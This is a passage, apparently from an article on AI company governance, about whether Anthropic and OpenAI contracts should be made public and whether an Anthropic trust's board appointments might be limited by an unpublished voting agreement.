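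Publishing the contracts would cost less, though it would reveal prices to competitors. Securities law has already forced Anthropic to publish redacted versions of many of its agreements. OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, and a listing would probably make more of its contracts public too.

loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. The voting agreement might restrict which directors the trust can appoint. If it does, the trust could be weaker than its four board seats suggest, whatever Anthropic's partners do.
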